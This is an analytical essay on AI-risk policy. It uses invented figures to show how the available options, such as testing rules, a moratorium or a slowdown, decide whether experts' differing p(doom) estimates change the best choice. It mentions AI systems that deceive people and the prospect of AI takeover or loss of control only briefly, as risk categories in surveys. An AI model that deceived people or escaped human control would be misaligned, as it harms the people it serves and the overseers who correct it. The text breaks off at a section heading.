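# How the available policy options determine which disagreements about AI risk matter

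## Background: risk estimates and the decisions they inform

Experts disagree about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and their published estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Sometimes this disagreement has to be resolved before policymakers can act. But if all the experts would choose the same policy from those available, the decision doesn't have to wait. Whether the disagreement affects the decision therefore depends on the available policies as much as on the estimates.

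### What a risk estimate contains

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a defined harm will occur by a defined date. In conversation, people often use the looser term "p(doom)" for the chance that AI ends in disaster. A percentage alone means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to, by what date, and what the person giving it assumed about the world in the meantime.

In a much-cited survey question from 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The question included no date and nothing about what governments or companies would be doing. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a later use of the question,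 adapted for an audience at Harvard University, with the word "unimpeded" added in parentheses. The median answer was about 50%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between, so nobody can say how much of the tenfold gap comes from the added word. But respondents could easily take "unimpeded" to rule out new restraints on AI, and would then be answering a different question from the one asked in 2023.

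The figure can change just as much when the same experts are asked about a different event. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters about harms of two sizes, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The figure also depends on the date, and in the rapid case the estimate for the larger catastrophe rose from 1% by 2030 to 10% by 2100.

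The institute's "slow" and "rapid" scenarios are defined by what AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The difference in estimated risk between them doesn't measure how much a law to slow AI down would reduce the risk, since progress might also be slow because the research turned out to be hard.

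A conditional risk estimate, by contrast, names the policy assumed to be in force. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came close to collecting such estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030. For dangerous capabilities, such as AI systems being able to deceive people, attack computer networks or help design weapons, the average estimate was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. For competitive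 dynamics, in which races between developers or states lead them to release unsafe systems, it fell from 16.6% to 7%. Even with mitigations, the average estimate was at least 5% for all 24 risks.

These percentages look alarming next to the Forecasting Research Institute's 1% by 2030, but much of the difference probably comes from the threshold for a catastrophe here, which a large enough financial loss could meet. Saeri and colleagues also kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid anchoring people on details, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages of policy. One expert who answered 12% might have assumed compulsory licences, while another who gave the same figure might have assumed voluntary testing.

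### How far apart the estimates are

Individual experts differ far more than panel medians reflect. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). This is his own estimate, not the company's, and he considers the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, told the BBC that month that 10% within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

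Other experts give both higher and lower estimates than these two men. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

Groups can be nearly as far apart. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.25 and a "skeptic" group put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. The figures appear to come from a project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk were brought together. With so few participants, the gap shows how much careful people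 can disagree but is weak evidence of how common each view is.

Lohn also doubts that experts should be asked for a single probability. He imagines someone who has seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three, but because the other three faces are unknown, the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Similarly, an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence on both sides, weighed at one to three, or very little evidence that happens to fall in the same ratio. Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

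I think this is a fair complaint about the numbers, though it does not let a decision-maker off choosing.

Two people might both put AI risk at 25%, one based on solid evidence and the other on something close to a guess. If they have to choose a policy today, they may well choose the same one, but the second person has more reason to fund research before choosing.

People at the two ends of the range disagree about fairly specific questions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests, including LeCun and Yampolskiy, made on a long-running interview podcast. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on what the technology can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects gradual development, with countermeasures appearing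 as threats do. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superhuman system to a perpetual motion machine, and holds that a fatal mistake allows no second attempt. Evidence could in principle narrow this dispute, but it may take years to arrive, and governments are choosing policies now.

### The options

An option set is the list of actions a decision-maker could take on a particular decision, including doing nothing new. Different decision-makers have different option sets. An AI company can immediately stop training its own model but cannot stop a competitor from training one, while a national legislature can bind every company in its territory but none abroad.

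Each policy option needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the set of policies assumed to hold if the decision-maker chooses nothing new. The business-as-usual scenario that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts is an example. A baseline includes existing rules. If a government already requires safety tests, a risk estimate that leaves them out describes a situation that government does not face.

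An incremental measure lets the most advanced AI development continue at roughly its present pace. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills of this kind, the Los Angeles Times reported. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems against state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

A moratorium, or pause, is a binding halt to a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed one for the United States in the same month. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules and review processes. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive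 performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). This raises the separate question of feasibility, meaning how likely an option is to be carried out if the decision-maker tries.

### When a difference in estimates changes the choice

Suppose two doctors examine the same patient, and one puts the chance that he has a serious illness at 5% while the other puts it at 50%. The only treatment is a course of tablets that costs little, does no harm and saves half of the people who have the illness. Both doctors would prescribe the tablets, so resolving their disagreement would not change the treatment.

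Now suppose that the hospital can also operate, and that the illness is always fatal unless it is cured. The operation kills ten patients in a hundred, whether or not they are ill, and cures every ill patient who survives it. Among a hundred patients like this one, the first doctor expects five to be ill and two or three of them to die if treated with the tablets, so on that estimate surgery would kill more people than it saved. The second doctor expects fifty to be ill and twenty-five of them to die if treated with the tablets, so she recommends the operation. Neither doctor has changed her estimate, but their disagreement, which made no difference before, now determines the treatment. A better diagnostic test, which could not have improved the first decision, might now be very useful.

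A disagreement is moot if its sides would choose the same option from the available set, and decision-relevant if they would choose different ones. The doctors' disagreement was moot when only the tablets were available, but decision-relevant when surgery was available. Their estimates were the same in both cases, so whether a disagreement is moot depends on the options as well as the estimates.

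An auditing rule is in some ways like the tablets and a moratorium like the operation, but the comparison has limits. Audits cost money, and some people in the industry who worry less about extinction object to guardrails that they think would needlessly slow American companies. Someone who puts the risk at effectively zero may therefore reject even a mild rule, just as a doctor certain that the patient is healthy would see no point in the tablets. The doctors know from past patients how well each treatment works, but nobody has comparable records for a halt to advanced AI development, so two people with the same risk estimate can disagree about a moratorium because they expect different results from it.

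Aryeh Englander, who researches methods for estimating AI risk, applies similar reasoning to p(doom). He would first work out, at least roughly, the probabilities at which the decision would change. He would then gather a range of plausible estimates from data, models and expert judgement, and after that ask whether more analysis is worth the effort. In his example, our decisions would be the same for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9. If all the plausible estimates lie within that range, a finer estimate would not change the decision, so the analysis can stop.

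Hubinger's "more than 10%" gives nearly all the information needed for a decision like the one in Englander's example, though it looks vague as a forecast because it covers both 11% and 90%. The concerned group's 25% and the Harvard audience's 50% would lead to the same choice, leaving aside the different events and dates they refer to. The skeptics' 0.1% would fall below the range for that choice and Yampolskiy's estimate above it, so their disagreements with the people inside the range could still matter.

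Englander chose 0.1 and 0.9 for illustration. He thinks finding the real thresholds is a much harder problem, because it depends on how much risk people will tolerate and how they should choose when they know very little. He suggests that if the probability of catastrophe is very low, a government might not restrict AI progress to prevent one, though it could regulate AI for other reasons. As the probability rises, larger sacrifices begin to look reasonable, and at the extreme people might consider bombing data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 for air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power.

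A range like Englander's holds only for the options considered in drawing it. If the choice is between an auditing law and no new law, risk estimates of 5% and 50% may well lead to the same decision. If a moratorium is also an option, there may be a switching point between them, which is a risk estimate at which the best option changes. Simple arithmetic can locate that point once someone has estimated each option's cost and how much risk it removes.

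The main international assessments of AI risk, such as the International AI Safety Report, present evidence to governments without recommending policies. Their writers therefore don't need to list the policy options they have in mind, and unstated assumptions about those options can affect which disagreements seem important.

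## Testing whether a disagreement changes the choice

Testing whether a disagreement about risk affects which option is best requires estimates of each option's cost and the share of the risk it would remove, as well as an estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. These figures determine the risk levels at which the best option changes. If none of those levels lies between the two sides' estimates of the risk, both sides would choose the same option.

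This section uses one example throughout. Its figures are invented and are not estimates of what real testing rules or a real moratorium would cost or achieve.

### The expected loss of an option

Call the probability of a catastrophe p and the loss if it happens L. With no new policy, the expected loss is p × L. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might destroy civilisation, uses the same relationship, the probability of an event times the average loss when it occurs. A policy removes some share r of the risk, and it has a cost c that people bear whether or not a catastrophe was ever coming. For any option, then:

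expected loss = p × L × (1 − r) + c

L and c can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. The cost c is everything people give up because of the policy, such as income or earlier access to medicines, minus any side benefits. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* uses "cost" this broadly for choices about patients, and treats a benefit as a negative cost. If testing rules caught so many ordinary software faults that the benefit exceeded everything people gave up, c would be negative, and even someone who thought the risk of catastrophe was zero would want the rules.

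In the example, L is 1,000. One expert puts p at 5% and another puts it at 50%, and they agree about everything else. Testing rules cost 2 and remove a tenth of the risk. The first expert expects a loss of 50 with no new policy and 47 (45 + 2) with testing rules. The second expects 500 without the rules and 452 with them. Both would choose the rules, even though the rules save 3 on the first expert's figures and 48 on the second's.

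### Where the best option changes

At some lower risk the rules would stop being worth their cost. Take two options, a and b, where b costs more and removes more of the risk. They are equally good when their expected losses are equal:

p × L × (1 − r_a) + c_a = p × L × (1 − r_b) + c_b

Collecting the costs on one side gives p × L × (r_b − r_a) = c_b − c_a, and dividing gives the switching point:

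switching point = (c_b − c_a) / (L × (r_b − r_a))

The numerator is the extra cost of b, and the denominator is the extra loss that b would prevent if a catastrophe were otherwise certain. For testing rules compared with no new policy, the threshold is 2 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 2%. Experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 50% are both above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't change the choice between these two options.

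Doctors use thresholds like this to decide whether to treat a patient. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer first described one in 1975, as the probability of disease at which a doctor with no more tests to order is indifferent between treating and not treating. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The same formula works for the testing rules. If a catastrophe is coming, they prevent a loss of 100 at a cost of 2, so B is 98. If none is coming, they still cost 2, so H is 2. B/H is then 49, and the threshold is 1/50, or 2% again.

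*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives a calculated threshold of 12% for treating tuberculosis in Rwanda. Two Rwandan doctors who put a patient's chance of having the disease at 20% and 80%, and who had no further test available, would both treat him. The threshold is lower when the disease is severe or contagious (a larger L), when the treatment is effective (a larger r), and when it is affordable and easy to tolerate (a smaller c). The same changes in L, r and c make a policy worthwhile at a lower risk in the AI example.

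Now add a moratorium that costs 150 and removes 60% of the risk.

| Option | Cost (c) | Share of risk removed (r) | Expected loss if p is 5% | Expected loss if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Testing rules | 2 | 0.1 | 47 | 452 |
| Moratorium | 150 | 0.6 | 170 | 350 |

The switching point between testing rules and the moratorium is (150 − 2) / (1,000 × 0.5), or 29.6%. The expert who estimates 5% still prefers testing rules, but the expert who estimates 50% now prefers the moratorium.

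Comparing the three options in pairs gives three risks at which two options are equally good. Only two of these, 2% and 29.6%, are switching points, where the best option in the whole set changes. The third is 25%, where the moratorium and no new policy each have an expected loss of 250, but testing rules are better than both, with an expected loss of 227. Each option's expected loss rises in a straight line as p rises, so an option that stops being best at one risk is never best again at a higher one. A disagreement between two experts therefore changes the choice only if a switching point lies between their estimates. Experts at 5% and 20% have a moot disagreement, and so do experts at 35% and 99%.

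The calculation goes wrong if the risk estimate already includes the policy's effect. An expert who expects governments to impose the moratorium anyway might state a risk of 20%, which is below the 29.6% threshold and so favors testing rules. But because the moratorium removes 60% of the risk, her estimate implies a 50% risk without it, which favors the moratorium. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a related problem in medicine, where doctors can double count an outcome by defining a disease as the outcome that treatment should prevent, as they do with a recurrent blood clot. The outcome then enters the calculation as both the probability and the harm. Their remedy is to treat the underlying condition as certain and calculate a threshold for the outcome instead. For AI, the remedy is to ask every expert for the risk under the same baseline.

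### What it costs to side with the wrong expert

The disagreement between experts who estimate 1% and 5% also affects the choice, because the 2% switching point lies between their estimates. But the stakes are too small to justify a government inquiry. If the true figure is 1%, adopting testing rules adds 1 to the expected loss, and if it is 5%, rejecting them adds 3.

Regret measures these stakes. If the right figure is 5% and the government imposes the moratorium, its expected loss is 170 instead of the 47 it could have had, a regret of 123. If the right figure is 50% and it chooses testing rules, its expected loss is 452 instead of 350, a regret of 102. The "right" figure here is the one that well-informed people would settle on after seeing much better evidence, since nobody can observe whether a 5% estimate of a one-off event was correct.

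A government that cannot tell which expert is right might give each an equal chance of being right. Its estimate is then 27.5%, just below the switching point, so it chooses testing rules and expects a loss of 249.5. If it could learn which expert was right before choosing, it would adopt testing rules in one case and the moratorium in the other, and its expected loss would be the average of 47 and 350, which is 198.5. The value of the information is the difference, 51. If the moratorium were not an option, the government would adopt testing rules whatever it learned, so the information would have no value.

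Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out this way of valuing information in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication outside its field. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so if someone is as likely to lose all his money on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same amount of information, even though the loss would presumably matter much more to him.

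In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract. It wins only if it bids less than every competitor, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost of doing the work. It doesn't know its cost, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest competing bid, which could be anywhere from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by just 1/96, while learning the lowest competing bid would raise it by 27/96. The competing bid's range is only twice as wide as the cost's, but learning that bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

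He also found that knowing both figures was worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. For AI policy, this is a reason to be careful about studying one uncertainty at a time, since a finding that looks useless alone may become useful when combined with another.

The government's figure of 51 depends on how much weight it gives each expert. If it gives the 50% expert a one-in-ten chance of being right, it will choose testing rules, and learning the answer is worth only 10.2. If it gives that expert a nine-in-ten chance, it will choose the moratorium, and learning the answer is worth 12.3. The value peaks at about 56, when the chance is just under 55% and the government's own estimate is at the switching point. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows more generally that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options, and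 less as the preference for one of them grows.

Howard treated the value of a clairvoyant's answer as an upper limit on the value of any real study. A research programme that identified the right expert 80% of the time would be worth 28.5. If it favoured the 50% expert, the government's estimate would rise to 41% and it would choose the moratorium. If it favoured the 5% expert, the estimate would fall to 14% and the government would keep to testing rules. A programme that was right 54% of the time would provide real evidence about AI risk but would be worth nothing for this decision, because even a result favouring the 50% expert would leave the government's estimate at 29.3%, still below the switching point.

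Studying first and deciding later is also an option, and medicine has a method for judging when to choose it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer considered a doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or order a test that has risks of its own. They derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result between them. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that having a test available splits a single threshold into two.

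The same thing happens in the AI example. Assume that a perfect study would cost 10, including the losses from waiting for it. The study is worth buying if the government's own estimate, formed by weighing the two experts, is between about 9% and 46%. Below that range, the government should adopt testing rules at once, and above it, the government should impose the moratorium at once. The experts still disagree in both cases, but the government is too confident in one of them for the study to be worth buying.

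### How a further option can end the dispute

Adding the moratorium made the disagreement matter, but a longer list of options does not always give people more to disagree about.

Suppose somebody designs a slowdown, perhaps a limit on how fast companies may increase the computing power they use for training, which removes 60% of the risk at a cost of 20. It removes as much risk as the moratorium for less than a seventh of the cost, so nobody has any reason to choose the moratorium. The switching point between testing rules and the slowdown is (20 − 2) / (1,000 × 0.5), or 3.6%, and both experts' estimates are above it. On the 5% estimate, the slowdown has an expected loss of 40, against 47 for testing rules. On the 50% estimate, it has an expected loss of 220, against 350 for the moratorium. Both experts would therefore choose the slowdown, even though their estimates of the risk still differ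 tenfold.

The value of finding out who is right was 0 with two options, 51 with three and 0 again with four. This fits the more general finding in *The Determinants of Information Value* that features of a decision do not consistently raise or lower the value of information. We can't tell whether a disagreement will matter by counting the options, so we have to calculate the value of resolving it.

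Funding the design of a new policy option can be more useful than funding research to settle a disagreement. Before the slowdown was an option, a government giving the two experts equal weight would have paid up to 51 to settle their dispute. The slowdown cuts its expected loss from 249.5 to 130 without settling the dispute, so designing it would have been the better use of money. This assumes that the slowdown is achievable. It is easy to invent an option on paper that removes most of the risk at very little cost, and such an option would make almost any disagreement irrelevant to the choice.

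### Policies that come in degrees

Testing rules and a moratorium are separate options, but many policies can be adjusted by degree. A government can require more or fewer tests, and it can set a computing limit high or low.

A policy of strictness s, from 0 to 1, removes a share s of the risk and costs 250 × s², so each further step costs more than the one before. The expected loss is 1,000 × p × (1 − s) + 250 × s². Tightening the policy slightly prevents loss at a rate of 1,000 × p and adds cost at a rate of 500 × s. The expected loss is lowest when these rates are equal, at s = 2p, up to the maximum of 1. The 5% expert therefore wants a strictness of 0.1, and the 50% expert wants 1.0.

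When the policy is a dial, as in this example, any two different estimates below 50% lead to different settings, so almost every disagreement is decision-relevant by the strict definition. Regret is then a better guide to which disagreements matter. Here it equals 1,000 times the square of the difference between the two estimates. If two experts estimate 5% and 6%, the regret is 0.1, which is negligible. If they estimate 5% and 50%, it is 202.5, whichever expert is wrong.

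Economists have seen other results change in the same way. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) studies irreversible development decisions, where keeping the option to develop later has its own value. It finds that some conclusions about choosing between full development and none need changing when developers can also choose any level in between.

Politics can limit how strict a policy can be. If the legislature will not pass anything stricter than 0.1, the 50% expert would still prefer 1.0, but the best she can get is 0.1, which is what the 5% expert wants. Both support the same bill, as does anyone whose estimate is above 5%. An expert at 1% would prefer 0.02, but her regret from getting 0.1 instead is only 1.6.

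The limit also changes the value of research that would show which expert is right. With the whole dial available and equal weight on the two experts, that value is about 51. It falls to 20 with a ceiling of 0.5 and to zero with a ceiling of 0.1. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* gives the general rule that the value of perfect information with full flexibility is an upper bound on its value with less flexibility.

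Under a ceiling of 0.1, the disagreement between the 5% expert and people who think the risk is high makes no difference to the bill before the legislature. But those people may think that the ceiling is too low, and that better evidence about the risk would raise it. If the ceiling rose, their disagreement with the expert could affect the choice.

### When nobody knows the numbers

The example gave both experts the same L, r and c. In practice these may be harder to agree on than p.

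*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the formula for expected loss does not supply an agreed value for humanity's future, so someone has to choose one. With the three original options, neither expert wants any new policy if L is below 40. Between 40 and 400, only the 50% expert thinks the testing rules are worth their cost, and between 400 and 592 both experts want them. Between 592 and 5,920, only the 50% expert wants the moratorium, and above 5,920 both do. So people who count the loss of all future generations as part of L, and who think that loss enormous, may find that a dispute between 5% and 50% doesn't change their choice, because both figures justify a moratorium. Other people, counting only those alive now, may find that neither figure justifies one.

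A range for L is often enough. An analyst who was sure only that L was between 6,000 and a million could still say that both experts should choose the moratorium over testing rules.

The share of risk that a moratorium removes may be the least reliable estimate, because it depends heavily on what other countries and companies do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) therefore includes a rival in its calculation of when a pause is worthwhile. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the case for keeping to an agreement depends on both the risk and the value of winning the race.

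In the example, even the expert who puts the risk at 50% prefers testing rules if the moratorium removes less than 39.6% of the risk. Two people who both put the risk at 50% can therefore disagree about a moratorium because one thinks it would remove 60% of the risk and the other thinks 30%. If a government that also puts the risk at 50% gave those two views equal weight, learning which was right would be worth 24. For a government that puts the risk at 5%, it would be worth nothing, because a moratorium would cost 150 even if it removed the whole risk, while testing rules leave an expected loss of 47. People who put the risk that low can oppose the moratorium without having an opinion about whether it would work.

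The risk estimates may be too vague to treat as single numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each figure reflects one person's judgement of things like how soon advanced AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. If the 5% expert means "2% to 10%" and the other means "30% to 70%", the vagueness doesn't change which option either prefers, because neither range crosses 29.6%. If the second expert means "20% to 80%", she has to decide how to weigh the possibilities within that range before she can say which option she prefers.

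The vagueness of an estimate also affects the value of research. The two people who put the risk at 25% would both choose testing rules here. If no study could change the estimate of the one with solid evidence, further research is worth nothing to her. The other is close to guessing. If he thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 5% or 45%, finding out which is worth 38.5 to him.

People who support or oppose a moratorium are already making assumptions about L, r and c, even if they don't write them down. Writing them down lets two people discover that they agree about the risk but disagree about whether a moratorium would work. With this many unknowns, though, the method may only make guesswork look precise. Even in medicine, where doctors have trial results for their treatments, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to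 determine the treatment threshold. The formula is also crude, since it treats a catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't.

### Other ways to choose

The analysis so far assumes that the decision-maker wants to minimize expected loss. Some decision-makers follow a different rule, which can move the switching point or remove it.

Whether a disagreement changes the choice can depend on how heavily the person choosing weighs different losses. Djulbegovic and colleagues include a weight for patients who mind harm from a treatment more than equal harm from the disease. A government might feel the same about harm caused by its own policy. If it counts that harm double, the switching point between testing rules and the moratorium doubles to 59.2%, and experts whose estimates are 5% and 50% both favor testing rules again.

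Intuition can have a similar effect. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* describes doctors who combine deliberate calculation with gut judgement. In that model, if a doctor feels that a treatment's harms outweigh its benefits by enough, the doctor will treat without a test only when the probability of disease is higher than the standard calculation requires.

People who would rather not assign a probability to each expert's being right can use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Among the three original options, the largest regret is 102 for testing rules, 123 for the moratorium and 150 for no new policy, so minimax regret selects testing rules.

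The drawback is that the most extreme estimate can decide the choice alone. If a third expert puts the risk at 99%, as Yampolskiy does, the largest regret for testing rules rises to 347, and minimizing the largest regret means choosing the moratorium. This holds even if everyone else considers the third expert's view very unlikely. Under expected loss, that view would count only in proportion to the weight it received.

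The choice under minimax regret can also depend on options that are not selected. In the example with two experts, consider the effect of adding a total ban, which costs 300 and removes the whole risk. If the 50% expert is right, the ban is the best option, with a loss of 300, so the regret from testing rules rises from 102 to 152. The moratorium's largest regret is still 123, and the ban's is 253, so the rule now selects the moratorium instead of testing rules. A government that gave the experts equal weight and minimised expected loss would choose testing rules with or without the ban. Under minimax regret, whoever draws up the list therefore has some influence over the result, even by adding options that the rule does not select.

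A third approach is to set a ceiling on the risk that remains after a policy is in place, then choose the cheapest policy that stays below it. Aviation and nuclear regulators use roughly this kind of limit, but AI companies have been slower to adopt one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, gave almost all of them less than 10% for how well they define the risk they will tolerate. xAI was a partial exception because it set a misuse threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it had no equivalent for losing control of a system. None of the companies stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, which this approach would need.

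If the ceiling is 1%, no option in the example meets it on either expert's estimate. On the 5% expert's figures, testing rules leave a risk of 4.5% and the moratorium leaves 2%. On the other expert's figures, they leave 45% and 20%. One response is to take the option that leaves the least risk, in which case both experts choose the moratorium. But the 5% expert then accepts an expected loss of 170 instead of 47, for the sake of a limit that the moratorium doesn't meet anyway. She might reasonably ask for a looser limit.

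The other response is to keep the ceiling and look for a better option. That option would have to remove at least 80% of the risk to satisfy the expert who puts it at 5%, and at least 98% to satisfy the one who puts it at 50%. Neither testing rules nor the moratorium comes close, so both experts would have to ask what is missing from the list of options.

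## Listing the options and estimating the risk under each

The switching points for testing rules and the moratorium came from a finished list of options that gave the cost and effect of each. Debates about AI rarely start with such a list. People argue about "regulation" or "a pause" without saying who would impose it or what would happen otherwise, and they quote risk estimates that already include a guess about which policies governments will adopt.

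### Whose decision it is

Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that people stop exchanging p(doom) estimates and instead name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This leaves open who would adopt the policy. An American regulator can issue a rule, several states can sign a treaty, and the leading AI companies can change how they work, but nobody can choose among all of these.

An option set starts with a named decision-maker, because the same word can mean different options for different decision-makers. A pause by one company covers only its own models, whereas a coalition of states might stop nearly all advanced development if the right states joined. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that when one developer stops, its rivals go on creating risk that everyone bears.

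This can determine whether a disagreement matters. The moratorium in the earlier example cost 150 and removed 60% of the risk, which is optimistic for a state acting alone. Suppose that a moratorium in one state costs the same but removes only 20%, because developers elsewhere carry on. Its switching point with testing rules is then 148 / (1,000 × 0.1), or 148%. No probability is that high, so even the expert who puts the risk at 50% would advise the state to choose testing rules. The same expert would recommend the moratorium to a coalition that could achieve the full 60%, so the dispute between 5% and 50% affects the coalition's choice but not the state's.

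A state can try to form a coalition, but it cannot choose whether other states sign, so it should list this option as "propose a treaty and negotiate". The chance that the others will sign is a matter of feasibility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the coalition itself in unusual detail, with draft text for an agreement to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, and a staged plan that builds up to the full agreement. The paper acknowledges that governments will not adopt the agreement immediately, but two experts who have read the draft can at least estimate the effect of the same treaty. They can also estimate the effect of the early stages separately, if a coalition would consider only those.

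### Doing nothing new

The option of doing nothing new needs as much description as the others, because companies will still follow their current plans and other governments will make their own decisions.

Two people who assume "nothing new" can mean different things by it. Saeri and colleagues' business-as-usual scenario ruled out new measures aimed at AI. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* describes a future in which the communities and research fields working on existential risk from misaligned AI barely grow in size or influence, and produce no highly surprising research. It still gives that future a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover. An expert could reasonably give different risk estimates for a world without new policy and a world without much new safety research.

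Voluntary promises also complicate the baseline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports that the company has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A law requiring such evaluators at Anthropic adds little if the baseline assumes that this arrangement will last, but it removes a larger share of the risk if the baseline assumes that the company might drop the arrangement under commercial pressure. The expert should say which assumption they used.

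It is hard to imagine a baseline with no safety effort. Companies want their products to do what customers ask, so they would do some work on making AI controllable even if nobody worried about catastrophe. In climate scenarios, it is easier to separate emissions from the measures that cut them. For AI, the sensible baseline includes the safety work that companies would do anyway, and a new policy gets credit only for what it adds.

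### How a vague option hides a switching point

Suppose the organisers of a survey ask the 5% expert and the 50% expert whether they favour "regulation" of advanced AI. Both say yes, but the 5% expert means testing rules and the 50% expert means the moratorium. The organisers report a consensus because both policies count as regulation. The experts will disagree when a legislature has to write the bill, because their risk estimates are on opposite sides of the 29.6% switching point.

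A vague question can also make a disagreement look wider than it is. If the survey arrived in a week when the news was full of moratorium bills, the 5% expert might answer no with a moratorium in mind. The survey would then count the expert as an opponent of regulation, even though they would vote for testing rules.

A pause "until conditions are met" also leaves its length open. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would last until a new regulator had set its rules, which might take one year or ten. Suppose, in the example's units, that a short pause costs 50, a long one costs 450, and either removes 60% of the risk. The switching point between testing rules and a pause is then 9.6% for the short pause and 89.6% for the long one. The expert whose estimate is 50% would support the short pause and oppose the long one, though the bill's wording is the same. A longer pause would probably remove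 more of the risk, so the true gap between the switching points may be narrower.

An option listed only as "testing rules" can be ambiguous. A rule that requires companies to run certain tests and publish the results is an incremental measure, but a rule that bars them from training a new system until it passes a test that nobody knows how to pass is in practice a moratorium. A usable entry in the list of options specifies which developers and systems the rule covers, what the developers must do or stop doing, when the duty begins and ends, and how the authorities will enforce it.

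A policy option is described in enough detail once filling in the rest would not change which option anybody's risk estimate favors. For example, giving companies 60 days to file a report instead of 30 hardly changes the policy's cost or effect, but letting them release a system that has failed a test may change both.

### Packages and plans that wait

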